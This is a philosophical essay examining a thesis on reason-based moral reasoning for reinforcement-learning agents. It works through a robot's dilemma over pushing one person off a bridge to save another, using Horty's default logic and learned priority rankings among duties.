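# Whether a reasoning agent may push one person off a bridge to save another from drowning

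## The bridge case and the claim that the push is justifiable

The bridge case is a thought experiment from machine ethics, the study of how artificial agents could behave ethically. An agent, such as a delivery robot, can reach a drowning person quickly only by crossing a narrow bridge. Another person is standing on the bridge, and the robot may push them into the water if it keeps going. The robot can either hurry, risking the life of the person on the bridge, or wait, risking the life of the person who is drowning.

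The case closely resembles a famous older one, in which pushing a man off a footbridge stops a runaway trolley and saves five people. Most people think that push is wrong. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) defends the push in the bridge case, or at least an agent that pushes for the right reasons.

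### Where the case comes from

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) places the case on a small grid with land to the north and south, water in between, and a narrow bridge. The agent starts on the northern shore and has to bring a package to a square on the southern shore as fast as possible. At each step it can move one square, stay put, or pull somebody out of a neighbouring water square. People wander around, and now and then one falls off the bridge. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where a person is standing, that person falls into the water.

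The agent's choice is usually easy. If someone is in the water and the bridge is clear, it should abandon its delivery and help. If someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, it should wait for them to cross, since a late delivery doesn't justify pushing anyone. The choice becomes hard when someone is in the water and a person on the bridge is blocking the agent's way.

Baum and colleagues call this a moral dilemma only in the weak sense that two moral requirements conflict. They don't commit to the view that every option is wrong. They set aside the question of what is right, which they regard as pressing but unanswered, and ask instead that the agent's action be morally justifiable. In their usage, an action is justifiable if the reasons that actually exist favour it overall, and justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall. In their example, the agent is obliged both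 to wait and to rescue, and when it can't do both, the rescue comes first.

Dargasz took over the setting and built a working version of the agent. Two of her changes matter for the ethics. The obligation towards the person on the bridge is now an obligation not to push them in, where before it was an obligation to wait. And the push became a matter of chance: a collision knocks the person into the water with a probability that the experimenter chooses. (Her basic simulation uses a probability of 1, so there the fall is still certain.)

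In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), from the same group, present a successor to this design. They illustrate it with a chatbot therapist, which has to balance considerations such as confidentiality against a patient's safety. The successor keeps the central idea that a machine should derive its moral limits from explicit reasons, in a component separate from the one that pursues its task. The bridge case is a toy example, but the design is meant to apply beyond such examples.

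### Reasons, and the theories behind them

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting in a certain way. For example, the fact that someone is drowning is a reason to pull them out, and the fact that someone is standing on the bridge is a reason not to barge across it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a reason. Some say it is the fact's proper role in deliberation, others say it is the fact's connection with something good or valuable, and some think that nobody can give an informative answer.

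Both of the agent's reasons are pro tanto, meaning that each has real force but other reasons can outweigh or override it. If the agent goes ahead with the rescue, the reason against pushing still has force, even though the reason to rescue outweighs or overrides it. That would explain why one might think the agent then owes the person who was pushed something, starting with help getting out of the water.

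Dargasz favors using reasons because she doesn't want to build a whole moral theory into the machine. Consequentialists hold that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. On her account, a programmer who gives the agent a penalty for each push and a reward for each rescue has sided with them, because the agent will then choose whichever option it expects to have the higher total. Deontologists judge an act by whether it conforms to certain rules or principles, so a programmer who writes a fixed list of duties into the agent sides with them instead. Dargasz points out that people often decide what to do without settling this dispute. They see a reason for each course of action and give one reason priority over the other.

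Neither consequentialism nor deontology quickly settles the bridge case. If the push is certain to drown one person and save the other, a consequentialist who counts only deaths would find the options tied, because one person dies either way. The choice then depends on how far the real situation departs from those certainties. Many deontologists would say that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and would tell the agent to wait. But a rule-based agent could instead have a rule that puts the rescue first, which Dargasz gives as an example of an instruction someone might write.

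### What Dargasz claims

Dargasz makes the claim in the introduction to the thesis, as an illustration. Suppose an agent learns to rank the obligation to rescue above the obligation not to push, and therefore pushes one person off a bridge to save another from drowning. Dargasz writes that such an agent "is, arguably, engaging in sound normative reasoning", and that this makes its action morally justifiable.

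Dargasz explains in a footnote that by "sound" she means the agent's capacity to make moral decisions grounded in valid normative reasons. This is much looser than the meaning in logic, where a sound argument is a valid one with true premises.

The word "arguably" qualifies the reasoning. Dargasz hedges on whether the ranking is sound, but she holds that if it is, the action is justifiable. A critic could deny that the rescue should come first, or accept the ranking and still deny that an agent who follows it acts justifiably.

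Later in the thesis, Dargasz narrows the claim with a restriction that is missing from the sentence in the introduction. The agent learns its ranking from what she calls a moral judge, which is the person, group or program that tells the agent which obligation it broke and why. She asks the reader to assume that this judge cannot tell how long the drowning person can stay afloat, or how likely a collision is to knock the other person in. Under such conditions "at least", she says, the ranking can arguably count as sound.

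In another passage, however, she suggests that morality "may very well demand" the rescue, even at the risk of a push. This is stronger than calling the push justifiable, since an act can be justifiable without being a duty. She also concedes that nobody would call such an act safe, and that it is hard to say what the right action is, if there is one.

### Two trolley cases and four differences

The philosopher Philippa Foot started the modern discussion in 1967 with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer from a track with five workers on it to a track with one. The literature mostly discusses two later variants. In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a footbridge above the track, next to a heavy man, and can stop the trolley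 only by pushing him in front of it, which would kill him and save the five.

Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man, even though the same number of people live and die in both cases. Dargasz cites the switch case in a footnote as an example of a persistent moral disagreement.

Like the footbridge case, the bridge case involves a bridge, a push and a rescue. But the two cases differ in four ways, some of which make the push easier to justify and others harder.

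Start with the numbers. There is one person in the water, where the trolley threatens five. This makes the push harder to defend, and by a lot. Whatever one thinks of the footbridge case, the argument for pushing the man is that four more people get to live. If only one person were on the track, that argument would be gone. The same goes for the switch case: why divert a trolley from one stranger to another? If the person on the bridge is certain to fall and certain to drown, the bridge case is in exactly that position. (At one point, while discussing agents that learn from rewards, Dargasz imagines several people drowning at once, and then the argument from numbers comes back. Her main case has one.)

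The push also plays a different role from the one in the footbridge case. There, the man's body stops the trolley, and without him the bystander could not save the five. In the bridge case, the person is in the way, and the rescue would go better if they weren't there. Their fall does not help the rescue, and Dargasz describes it as a side effect. Many philosophers think it is worse to harm somebody as a means than as a side effect of doing something worthwhile, an idea traditionally called the doctrine of double effect. If they are right, this push is easier to defend than the one on the footbridge, and the bridge case is more like the switch case.

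The reasoning from the trolley cases only partly carries over to the bridge case. Pulling the lever redirects an existing danger, whereas on the bridge the agent itself hits the person. Neither trolley case shows whether anyone may shove aside an obstructor, meaning an innocent person whose presence blocks the way to someone's safety.

In the footbridge case, the man is stipulated to die if pushed, but the person on the bridge may keep their footing. One of Dargasz's simulations puts the probability of a fall at one half. Suppose that waiting meant certain death for the person in the water, that crossing meant a certain rescue, and that anyone who fell in would drown. Crossing would then cut the expected number of deaths from one to one half. The chance that the person won't fall therefore also makes the push easier to defend, and can partly make up for there being only one person to save.

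How much it helps depends on the version of the case. On Baum and colleagues' grid, stepping onto the occupied square always puts the person in the water. The sentence in Dargasz's introduction describes an agent that "decides to push" somebody, which sounds like more than taking a risk.

The last difference is that the person who falls in doesn't have to die, because the agent can rescue them too. In Dargasz's simulation, the agent rescued the person it had knocked in before the one it had set out to save, because it had learned to rescue whoever was nearest first. In the basic version of the case, it got everybody out alive. When everyone survives, the agent has saved a life by soaking and frightening someone else and exposing them to a danger they never agreed to, which is much easier to defend than killing them.

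However, the push leaves two people in hazardous water with still only one rescuer, so time spent rescuing one delays the rescue of the other. If pulling out the pushed person makes the agent too late to save the person who was already drowning, the push has endangered someone and saved nobody. If the agent leaves the pushed person until last, that person may drown, despite having been safe before the push.

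Three of the differences from the trolley cases favour the push and one counts against it, but that one removes the main argument for pushing there. The defence therefore has to rest on the other three, and two of those depend on the details. If the fall is certain and a second rescue is impossible, the only remaining point in favour of the push is that the agent doesn't use the person on the bridge as a means. This removes an objection to the push but gives no reason to prefer one person's life to another's. The case for pushing is much stronger if a fall is unlikely and there is plenty of time to pull everyone out. Dargasz acknowledges that intuitions here can shift with the likelihood of the fall, the severity of the harm, and the chance of still reaching the drowning person in time without harming anyone.

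### Three questions to keep apart

How well the agent reasons depends on whether it has considered all the important facts and whether it is plausible to rank the rescue above its other reasons.

Whether the push is permissible is a question about the act, separate from whether the agent reasoned well. An agent can reason carefully from wrong information, since the person in the water may be a strong swimmer who was never in danger. An agent can also do something permissible by luck, if it follows a crude rule to rush towards anyone in the water and rushing happens to be permissible in that case. Dargasz draws a conclusion about the act from the quality of the reasoning, so the claim needs an argument connecting the two.

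Someone who hears that a robot pushed a person off a bridge will probably recoil, much as most people do at the footbridge case. Perhaps they are noticing something that makes the push wrong. But they may be reacting to a feature that the bridge case doesn't have, such as the use of the man's body in the footbridge case, or to one that makes no moral difference.

Defenders of the push can't simply dismiss such reactions either. A moral intuition is a judgement about a case that seems right without being inferred from a principle. Baum and colleagues rely on one themselves when they find it "intuitively convincing" that an agent which puts the rescue first has good reasons for what it does. If intuitions count for nothing, the push loses that support too.

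## How the agent reasons its way to the push

Dargasz's agent works out its duties with default logic, a formal system for drawing conclusions from rules that have exceptions. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised the system, and the philosopher John Horty built a theory of reasons on it in a 2007 article and a 2012 book, both called *Reasons as Defaults*. In default logic, unlike ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion may no longer follow when premises are added. An agent that knows only that someone is standing on the bridge concludes that it must not push. It can decide to push only if learning that someone is drowning on the far side leads it to withdraw that conclusion.

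### Facts, rules and tests

The agent reasons from background facts, default rules and a ranking of the rules. Call the set of background facts W. The facts that matter morally in the bridge case are B, "there is a person on the bridge", and D, "there is a person in the water". The trained agent has two default rules:

- δ1: B → C, where C is the obligation not to push
- δ2: D → R, where R is the obligation to rescue as fast as possible

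The arrow means that the fact supports the obligation unless something defeats the rule. For Horty, the reason is the fact on the left of the arrow, so D is a reason and R is what it is a reason for. (C is weaker than Baum and colleagues' obligation to wait, because an agent can avoid pushing people while walking right up to them.)

In the ranking, δ1 < δ2 means δ2 has the higher priority. Horty doesn't require a ranking for every pair of rules, since two reasons may be equally strong or too different to compare.

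The agent also has to notice when its obligations conflict. At each step, it works out which moves would comply with each obligation. Dargasz counts only one move as complying with the obligation to rescue, the one that the agent's trained rescue policy selects. Any move complies with the obligation not to push if the agent estimates that the move is unlikely enough to knock somebody into the water. If no move complies with both obligations, the agent adds ¬(C ∧ R) to W, which means that it can't fulfil both.

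A scenario, in Horty's terminology, is any set of rules that the agent might accept as a basis for acting. With two rules there are four scenarios: neither rule, δ1 alone, δ2 alone, and both. To assess a scenario, the agent supposes that it has accepted those rules, and then applies four tests to every rule it knows:

- A rule is triggered if its premise follows from W and the conclusions of the accepted rules.
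- A rule is conflicted if W and the conclusions of the accepted rules imply that its own conclusion is false.
- A rule is defeated if there is a triggered rule with a higher priority whose conclusion, together with W, implies that the lower rule's conclusion is false.
- A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if the binding rules are exactly the rules the agent supposed it had accepted. An ideal reasoner could settle on these rules, because accepting them gives it no reason to add or drop any. The agent then acts on the conclusions of a proper scenario.

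### Working through the cases

When someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, W = {B}. If the agent accepts only δ1, then δ1 is triggered because B is in W, and δ2 is not triggered because D is missing. Nothing contradicts C or defeats δ1, so δ1 is the only binding rule and {δ1} is proper. The empty scenario fails because δ1 would bind even though the agent hadn't accepted it. Any scenario that includes δ2 also fails, because nothing triggers δ2. The agent must therefore not push. It can carry on with its delivery, but a filter known as a shield removes any move that would break the obligation.

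If instead someone is in the water and the bridge is empty, then W = {D}, and the same steps make {δ2} the only proper scenario. The agent therefore follows the rescue policy and postpones the delivery.

Next, suppose that both facts hold but the duties don't clash, perhaps because the person in the water is on the agent's own side or the agent is still several steps away from the occupied square. Then W = {B, D}, both rules are triggered, and their conclusions are compatible. The only proper scenario is {δ1, δ2}, since accepting one rule leaves the other binding. Ranking the rules would make no difference, because a higher rule defeats a lower one only if their conclusions clash. Even an agent that puts the rescue first must avoid collisions as long as its next rescue move is also a safe one.

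The agent checks for clashes only one move ahead, so it doesn't see the dilemma coming. It walks towards the bridge with both duties in force. The conflict arises when it is standing next to the person on the bridge and its rescue policy selects a move onto their square. At that point W = {B, D, ¬(C ∧ R)}. Both rules are triggered in every scenario, and the remaining tests come out as follows:

| Scenario tried | Conflicted rules | Binding rules, no ranking | Binding rules, δ1 < δ2 |
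|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | None | δ1 and δ2 | δ2 |
| δ1 alone | δ2 | δ1 | None |
| δ2 alone | δ1 | δ2 | δ2 |
| Both rules | δ1 and δ2 | None | None |

Without a ranking, there are two proper scenarios, {δ1} and {δ2}. The dilemma has the same structure as a classic example of Reiter's, which Thomason (2012) describes in *Reasons as Defaults*, his review of Horty's book. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. By default, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, so one consistent set of conclusions includes that Nixon is a pacifist and another that he is not.

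The agent chooses between its two scenarios at random, because Dargasz wants to keep it from getting stuck like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. If it chooses {δ1}, the obligation to rescue no longer applies, so the agent goes back to its delivery and makes whichever safe move serves that best. This may take it away from the bridge, and in Dargasz's worked example it walks off to the left. On the next step it reasons afresh, and if its rescue policy now selects a safe move back to the right, both duties apply again and it returns. An agent that doesn't rank the two duties could go back and forth like this while somebody drowns.

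When δ2 ranks above δ1, {δ1} is no longer a proper scenario. The rescue rule, δ2, defeats δ1 because it is triggered, has higher priority, and has a conclusion that can't be fulfilled together with C. The only proper scenario left is {δ2}, so the agent steps onto the occupied square.

The agent is obliged, not just permitted, to make the only move that complies with R, because R is binding. W and R together also imply ¬C, so under the definition of "ought" that Dargasz adopts, the agent ought to make a move that breaks the obligation not to push. The derivation therefore matches her remark that morality may demand the rescue, which is stronger than the claim in her introduction.

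### Two accounts of "ought"

When there is more than one proper scenario, it is unclear what the agent ought to do, and Horty offers two answers. On the conflict account, the agent ought to do something if at least one proper scenario supports it. On the disjunctive account, the agent ought to do something only if all of them support it. Thomason describes the same two approaches in terms of sets of conclusions, and says that the first allows oughts to conflict while the second does not.

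Baum and colleagues and Dargasz both give these definitions the wrong way round. They require support from every set of conclusions on the conflict account, and from at least one set on the disjunctive account. Horty's names for the accounts fit only his own definitions. In the unranked dilemma, the conflict account implies that the agent ought to refrain from pushing and also ought to rescue, although it can't do both. The disjunctive account implies only that the agent ought to either refrain from pushing or rescue, because that is all the two scenarios have in common.

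The mistake seems to be confined to the definitions. Both works go on to say that the agent follows a disjunctive obligation to fulfil all the duties in one scenario or all the duties in another, as in Horty's disjunctive account. The two accounts differ in how they judge an agent that chose {δ1} and left a person to drown. On the conflict account, it failed to do something it ought to have done, as it would have whichever scenario it chose, while on the disjunctive account it did everything it ought to have done. The mix-up does not affect the push, because once the rescue has priority there is only one proper scenario and the two accounts agree.

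Thomason doubts that either approach suits an agent that has to act. Plans need to be specific, and what several plans have in common may not be a coherent plan. He thinks a reasoned choice between the alternatives should be possible.

In an example of Jahn and colleagues' later design, a patient tells a chatbot therapist that they are going to hurt themselves and asks it not to intervene. The ranking doesn't settle which duty comes first, so the part of the system that chooses actions decides. It can estimate how serious the risk is and whether an intervention would work. It may also consider its own task, so in the bridge case a late parcel could determine what the agent does. If this design were applied to that case, an agent without a ranking could consider how long the person in the water has left. If the agent had learned δ1 < δ2, the ranking would settle the choice before it could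 consider this.

### How a single correction installs the ranking

The agent starts with no rules and no ranking. If it walks past a drowning person, the moral judge corrects it with the pair (R, D), where R is the obligation it broke and D is the fact that gave rise to that obligation. The agent then adds the rule D → R, which is δ2. It can learn δ1 the same way, after knocking someone off the bridge.

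Now suppose the agent has both rules but no ranking. It meets the dilemma, happens to choose {δ1}, and does not save the drowning person. A judge who puts the rescue first returns (R, D) again. The agent already has this rule, so it only ranks it above every rule in the scenario it acted on. That scenario was {δ1}, so the agent records δ1 < δ2 and pushes the next time it meets the dilemma.

The judge said only that the agent should have rescued somebody because they were drowning. It didn't mention rankings or pushing, and the agent inferred the ranking from what it had just done. Baum and colleagues see this kind of feedback as an advantage, because people naturally criticise each other by saying what someone should have done and why. *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, a 2022 paper by Ilaria Canavotto and Horty, inspired the update rule. Its model is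 the common law, where courts build up the law one ruling at a time.

A judge with the opposite view could teach the agent the opposite ranking just as quickly. If the agent had chosen {δ2} and pushed, the reply (C, B) would have ranked δ1 above δ2, and the agent would have refused to push from then on. Default logic itself doesn't determine either ranking, so the priority of the rescue comes entirely from the judge.

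The agent then applies one remark about one case to every later case with the same morally relevant facts, which seems a lot to infer from it. Perhaps the judge objected because the person in the water had only seconds left, and would have approved of waiting if that person had been clinging to a log. The judge has no way to say so in the feedback. In his review, Thomason asks more generally how someone who learns a default rule from experience can tell evidence against the rule from a mere exception to it, and he isn't sure that anyone has a good answer. The agent in effect assumes that there are no exceptions unless the judge complains again.

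A second complaint can make things worse if it contradicts the first. Suppose the agent has learned δ1 < δ2 and pushes someone, and a different member of the judging panel returns (C, B). An agent that applied the update rule literally would add δ2 < δ1 and keep the old ranking. Each rule would then defeat the other, so neither could bind when the two duties clashed, which is the situation both judges cared about. Horty's definition forbids circular rankings, so a programmer would have to decide which correction takes priority. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work and propose starting with an automated judge that never contradicts itself.

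Dargasz's judge is a program of this kind. It may still differ from the agent on how to carry out a duty, such as whom to rescue first, so she has the agent ignore any correction that names a duty the agent had already recognised.

### What a fixed ranking leaves out

B and D are each either true or false. B is true whether there is one person on the bridge or two. Once a move is risky enough to count as unsafe, the likelihood and severity of a fall do not affect the ranking. The ranking is also the same whether the person in the water has ten seconds left or ten minutes.

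The phrase "as fast as possible" makes this worse. Only one move complies with R, so pausing for a single step counts as a failure to rescue. The agent therefore finds a conflict, and pushes, even when it could wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in plenty of time. Most people wouldn't call that a dilemma, because they would wait and then rescue.

Allowing only one move can also create a conflict when a harmless route exists. For example, there may be two equally quick routes, one of them blocked by a person. In Baum and colleagues' version, any move that begins a rescue complies with the duty, so the clear route satisfies both obligations. In Dargasz's version, if the rescue policy has settled on the blocked route, the agent finds a conflict and knocks the person into the water. δ1 does nothing to prevent this, but the reward used in her training makes it unlikely, since the policy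 earns that reward only when nobody is left in the water, and knocking someone in adds a second rescue.

Once δ1 is defeated, it no longer affects what the agent does. We would expect a pro tanto reason to keep some influence even when it is outweighed. Someone who felt they had to squeeze past a stranger on a narrow bridge, for example, would still have reason to shout a warning and to pass on the side where a fall was less likely. In the agent, however, C drops out of the list of binding obligations, and the shield that enforces it switches off. If the person on the agent's bridge falls in, D is true of them too, so the agent has a reason to pull them out. But this is the same reason it has to help anyone in the water, and the theory does not record that the agent put them there.

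The agent also can't represent undercutting defeat, in which a fact cancels a reason without favouring the opposite course. For example, if the person in the water is a lifeguard on a training exercise, their being there is no reason to rescue them. Horty's 2007 article *Reasons as Defaults* covers undercutting, but the agent's logic includes only the simpler kind of defeat, in which two conclusions clash.

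### Letting expected outcomes set the ranking

Dargasz regards the neglect of expected outcomes as a notable limitation, particularly because she wants people with consequentialist intuitions to be able to use the framework too. As one remedy, she considers lowering the standard for a rescue. The agent would count as fulfilling R if its expected return, the average reward it can expect from the rescue, exceeded a threshold. If the expected return stayed above the threshold when the agent waited for a step, waiting would comply with R. The two rules would no longer conflict, so both would bind and the agent would wait.

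She is uneasy about this because the threshold would determine the agent's choice without being visible. The agent's theory would still rank the rescue first, and an onlooker who asked why the robot was standing still might be told that it was fulfilling its duty to rescue.

Her alternative makes the role of outcomes explicit, using what Horty calls a variable priority default theory. The agent derives a ranking of its rules in each situation from further default rules, instead of having a fixed one. Horty gives every rule a name (d1 for δ1, d2 for δ2) and adds a symbol for priority, so that d1 ≺ d2 states that δ2 outranks δ1. A default rule can then have such a statement as its conclusion. W also includes the principles that no rule outranks itself and that priority is transitive. The ranking in a scenario consists of the priority statements that follow from W and the conclusions of the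 accepted rules.

Let T be the claim that the agent has at least one move that respects C and leaves the expected return of the rescue above a threshold. Dargasz's proposal then comes to two extra rules (her own formulas number δ1 and δ2 the other way round):

- δ3: T → d2 ≺ d1
- δ4: ¬T → d1 ≺ d2

Suppose that the duties clash but T is true, because there is enough time to wait. If the agent tries {δ1, δ3}, then δ3 ranks δ1 above δ2, δ1 defeats δ2, and the binding rules are δ1 and δ3, the same rules it tried. If it tries {δ2, δ3}, then δ3 still ranks δ1 above δ2, so δ1 defeats δ2, one of the rules it tried. So {δ1, δ3} is the only proper scenario, and the agent doesn't push. When T is false, the same steps lead to {δ2, δ4}, and the agent pushes.

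These rules handle the easy case much better than a fixed ranking, but they have gaps. If T is true, some safe move keeps the rescue on track, but the rules don't require the agent to make that move. Once R is defeated, the agent returns to its delivery. It could use up the spare time on that, find that T has become false, and then push. In the simplest bridge case this may do no harm, since the package is going across the same bridge and the agent's best move is probably to stand still.

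The other, more serious gap is that T is also false when the rescue is hopeless, because if no move meets the threshold, no safe move does. The agent would then put the rescue first and push someone for nothing. To prevent this, δ4 would need a further condition that crossing at once would give the rescue a good enough chance. Another rule would have to give δ1 priority when crossing wouldn't help.

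The threshold must also be set carefully, because an expected return can depend on how soon a rescue happens as well as how likely it is. In Dargasz's simulations, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. If an immediate rescue is worth 1, a certain rescue on the fifth step is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and one on the sixth step is worth about 0.59. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent would push someone to avoid a one-step delay that put nobody's life at risk.

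Dargasz calls such thresholds ethical hyperparameters, meaning settings that look technical but involve a moral choice. She thinks programmers shouldn't set them alone and that the moral judge's feedback should shape them. She also insists that the judge must be free to use no threshold, since requiring one would impose consequentialist thinking on people who reject it.

### Splitting the duty to rescue

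Dargasz's other repair keeps the ranking fixed and splits the duty to rescue in two. "Rescue before they drown" ranks highest, followed by "do not push" and then "rescue as fast as possible". This adds a rule δ5: D → L, where L is the obligation to rescue the person before they drown, and the ranking becomes δ2 < δ1 < δ5.

If there is time to wait, C clashes with R but not with L. The rule against pushing defeats the demand for speed, and nothing defeats the other two rules, so the only proper scenario is {δ1, δ5}. The agent therefore waits. Under the expected-outcome rules it might wander off for too long, but here L still excludes any move that would make the rescue too late. Once the bridge is clear, R no longer clashes with anything and the agent has to hurry again.

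This works only if more than one move can comply with L. If L, like R, required the single move that a rescue policy selects, waiting would violate L and the split would achieve nothing. So L must limit what the agent may do, and the agent complies as long as its next move leaves enough time.

If there is no time to wait, C clashes with L as well. Then δ5 defeats δ1, and the agent crosses. (Oddly, δ1 still defeats δ2, because a rule can defeat another while being defeated itself. No harm comes of this here, since with no time to spare, the only way to arrive before the person drowns is to go at once.)

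If nobody could reach the person in time, the result depends on what happens to a duty that no one can fulfil. If the duty lapses, the agent is left with δ1 ranked above δ2, and it doesn't push. That is a better result than the expected-outcome rules give as Dargasz states them.

The split is awkward in a variant of the bridge world that Dargasz describes, where people in the water can't get out by themselves but never drown. There, L never forces the agent to act, and "do not push" always outranks speed. This is desirable if the person on the bridge moves on after a while. But if they stay where they are and there is no other way across, the agent leaves someone in the water forever.

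Both repairs also require an estimate of how long the person can stay afloat. When Dargasz defends the simple ranking, she assumes the moral judge doesn't have this information.

### Ranking reasons and weighing them

People often talk about weighing reasons, as if each had some amount of force and the stronger side won. An agent trained on rewards does something close to this. Suppose that crossing at once, rather than waiting, raises the chance of saving the person in the water by q and kills the person on the bridge with probability p. If the two deaths count equally and nothing else matters, the agent should cross when q is greater than p. If waiting would lower the chance of a rescue from 90% to 80%, and crossing at once has a 50% chance of killing the person on the bridge, then q is 0.1 and p is 0.5, so an agent that weighs the reasons waits. An agent with the fixed ranking δ1 < δ2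 pushes, and would do so even if q were 0.001.

Lesser reasons also can't add up in a ranking. If each of ten people on the bridge gave the agent a separate reason not to push, δ2 would defeat all ten rules one at a time. The same feature can protect people. If its designers chose the numbers badly, an agent that adds up rewards might find that enough punctual deliveries outweigh pushing someone. Dargasz's agent can't make that trade, because its delivery never counts as a moral reason.

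Her expected-outcome rules fall between ranking and weighing. They take account of the chance of a rescue, but the risk to the person on the bridge enters only when the agent decides which moves count as safe. In the example above, leaving aside any discount for delay, the agent would wait if the threshold was below 80% and push if it was above, and the 50% risk of killing someone wouldn't affect the ranking. A designer could put that risk into the premise, so that "do not push" took priority whenever waiting had fewer expected deaths. The agent would then reach the same verdict as one that weighs, and the ranking would only record the result of a calculation. The rule would still have the advantage that people could read and dispute the comparison, whereas a reward-trained agent's trade-offs are implicit in its policy.

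With the split duty, the risk to the person on the bridge doesn't affect the ranking. The repair prevents pushes when waiting would save everyone. But suppose the person in the water will certainly drown if the agent waits, and crossing will save them but almost certainly kill the person on the bridge. "Rescue before they drown" still comes first, so the agent crosses.

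## Whether sound reasoning makes an act justifiable

When the agent steps onto the occupied square, it does what its rules and ranking imply. That explains how it arrived at the push, but an agent with the opposite ranking could give an equally tidy derivation for standing still. To show that the push is morally justifiable, Dargasz needs something that connects good reasoning with justifiable action. She supplies the parts in different chapters of her thesis, and they fit together like this:

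1. If normative reasons sufficiently support an act, the act is morally justifiable.
2. An agent that reasons soundly, and acts on its reasoning, does what normative reasons sufficiently support.
3. It is sound to rank the rescue above not pushing.
4. The agent acts on that ranking when it pushes.

Therefore, the push is morally justifiable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The fourth premise is the least open to doubt. Dargasz designed the agent so that it can't act against the obligations it derives, and she concludes that the main challenge is ensuring that its reasoning is sound.

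### How much support is enough

The first premise is false without the word "sufficiently", which Dargasz leaves out when she restates the premise in her discussion of the results. Almost any act has some reason in its favour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a joke is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but it will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought not to tell the joke, however funny it is. Similarly, the fact that someone is drowning gives the agent a reason to cross the bridge even if the bridge will be clear in a second and the push would be fatal, but that reason can't justify the push unless it holds up against the reasons not to push.

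The first premise also concerns only the act and the reasons for it, not what went on in the agent. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) takes the same view of justification. It distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons, which move somebody to act. In its example, a man donates blood because he wants a convenient test for an infection he thinks he has. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. The paper also compares justification to a legal appeal, where the higher court asks whether the reasons given for a decision are good and doesn't try to find out what really moved the trial judge.

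If they are right, a robot run by an inscrutable neural network could push someone just as justifiably as Dargasz's agent does. The agent's explicit reasoning would make its decision easier to check but wouldn't help justify the push.

In *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them*, a 2017 paper on "computational intelligence", Baum, Köhl and Schmidt tie permissibility more closely to why the system acted. They imagine a bank's hiring program that puts a young black woman at the bottom of its list. They think the permissibility of the decision depends on whether the program acted on her lack of experience or on a bias against people of colour. On the bridge, their view would distinguish a robot that pushes in order to reach the drowning person from one that pushes to deliver its parcel on time and happens to arrive when help is needed. But they don't think acting for a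 reason is enough. A system can accurately explain why it did something impermissible, because the reasons it acted on may not have been good. So on either view, the agent's reason for pushing has to be good enough, and only the claim that its reasoning is sound could assure us of that.

### Two meanings of "sound"

In a footnote, Dargasz equates soundness with the agent's "capacity to make moral decisions grounded in valid normative reasons". Elsewhere she adds that a sound reasoner needs a comprehensive set of reasons and a plausible order of priority among them. This leaves open what makes a reason valid or an order plausible, which could be settled in two very different ways.

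If soundness means only that the reasoning is coherent and the moral judge approves of it, sound reasoning does not guarantee that an act has sufficient support. The agent in Dargasz's experiments meets both conditions, since its logic is consistent and its judge is a program that puts the rescue first. But a second agent with the same two rules and the same logic could be trained by a judge with the opposite ranking. When the duties conflict, that agent waits with its judge's approval, and the person in the water may drown. If coherence and approval guaranteed sufficient support, the reasons would support pushing in one case and waiting in the other, even if the two situations were identical. The only difference would be who trained the agent, which is not a reason to push anybody.

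If "sound" means coherent and approved, the second premise is false, even if the reasons support both acts well enough. A much worse judge could teach an agent that a late parcel is a reason to hurry and that this reason outranks all others. That agent would be coherent and have its judge's full approval, but it would knock people into the river to save a minute, which nobody would call justifiable.

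An act doesn't become justifiable because more people approve of it. Babic and colleagues point out that a whole population could agree on a practice such as slavery and the practice would still be wrong. Dargasz similarly worries that if the feedback came from public opinion, the system might commit its builders to ethical relativism without anyone noticing. She suggests involving ethicists, which might well improve the feedback. However, an ethicist's approval is also only evidence that a ranking is right. If that approval made the ranking right, this would still be relativism, based on the views of fewer people.

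Alternatively, sound reasoning might require an agent to recognize the actual reasons and how they actually compare. The second premise then seems true, since an agent that gets this right will do what the reasons support. But the third premise becomes the claim that the reason to rescue actually takes priority over the reason not to push, which is the point in dispute. Anyone who thinks the push is wrong will reject this premise on the same grounds as the conclusion.

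The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* similarly treats it as presumably wrong to kill one innocent person to save two strangers, because the right to life outweighs the good consequences. This doesn't refute the ranking, since the person on the bridge might not fall or drown, and whether a rescuer may push someone aside needs a separate argument. But it means Dargasz can't take the priority of the rescue for granted.

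No single reading of "sound" makes both premises safe to accept. I suspect the argument seems better than it is because readers naturally take the word in the easy sense when checking that the agent has learned its lesson, and in the demanding sense when concluding that the reasons support the push.

### What Dargasz concedes

Dargasz sees at least part of this difficulty. She concedes that settling conclusively what counts as sound normative reasoning "would presuppose access to an ethical ground truth", which her approach is meant to do without. She denies that this undermines the approach, because she wants the agent's reasoning to guarantee certain desirable properties, such as competence, trustworthiness and justifiability, rather than decisions that are correct in an absolute sense.

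Justifiability is one of those properties, and on her own account it depends on the soundness of the reasoning, so she can't guarantee justifiability while leaving soundness open. She comes close to saying so at the end of the same discussion, where she writes that any claim about the justifiability of the agent's actions still needs an account of what makes a reason good and who should have the authority to judge.

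Jahn and colleagues keep the same position in their later design. They say that a reason-based approach doesn't require committing to a single ethical ground truth, and that the quality of the agent's theory depends on the quality of the feedback the agent gets. They suggest studying that dependence formally. Such a study might show how mistakes in the feedback spread through the theory, but the researchers would first need some view about which feedback was mistaken.

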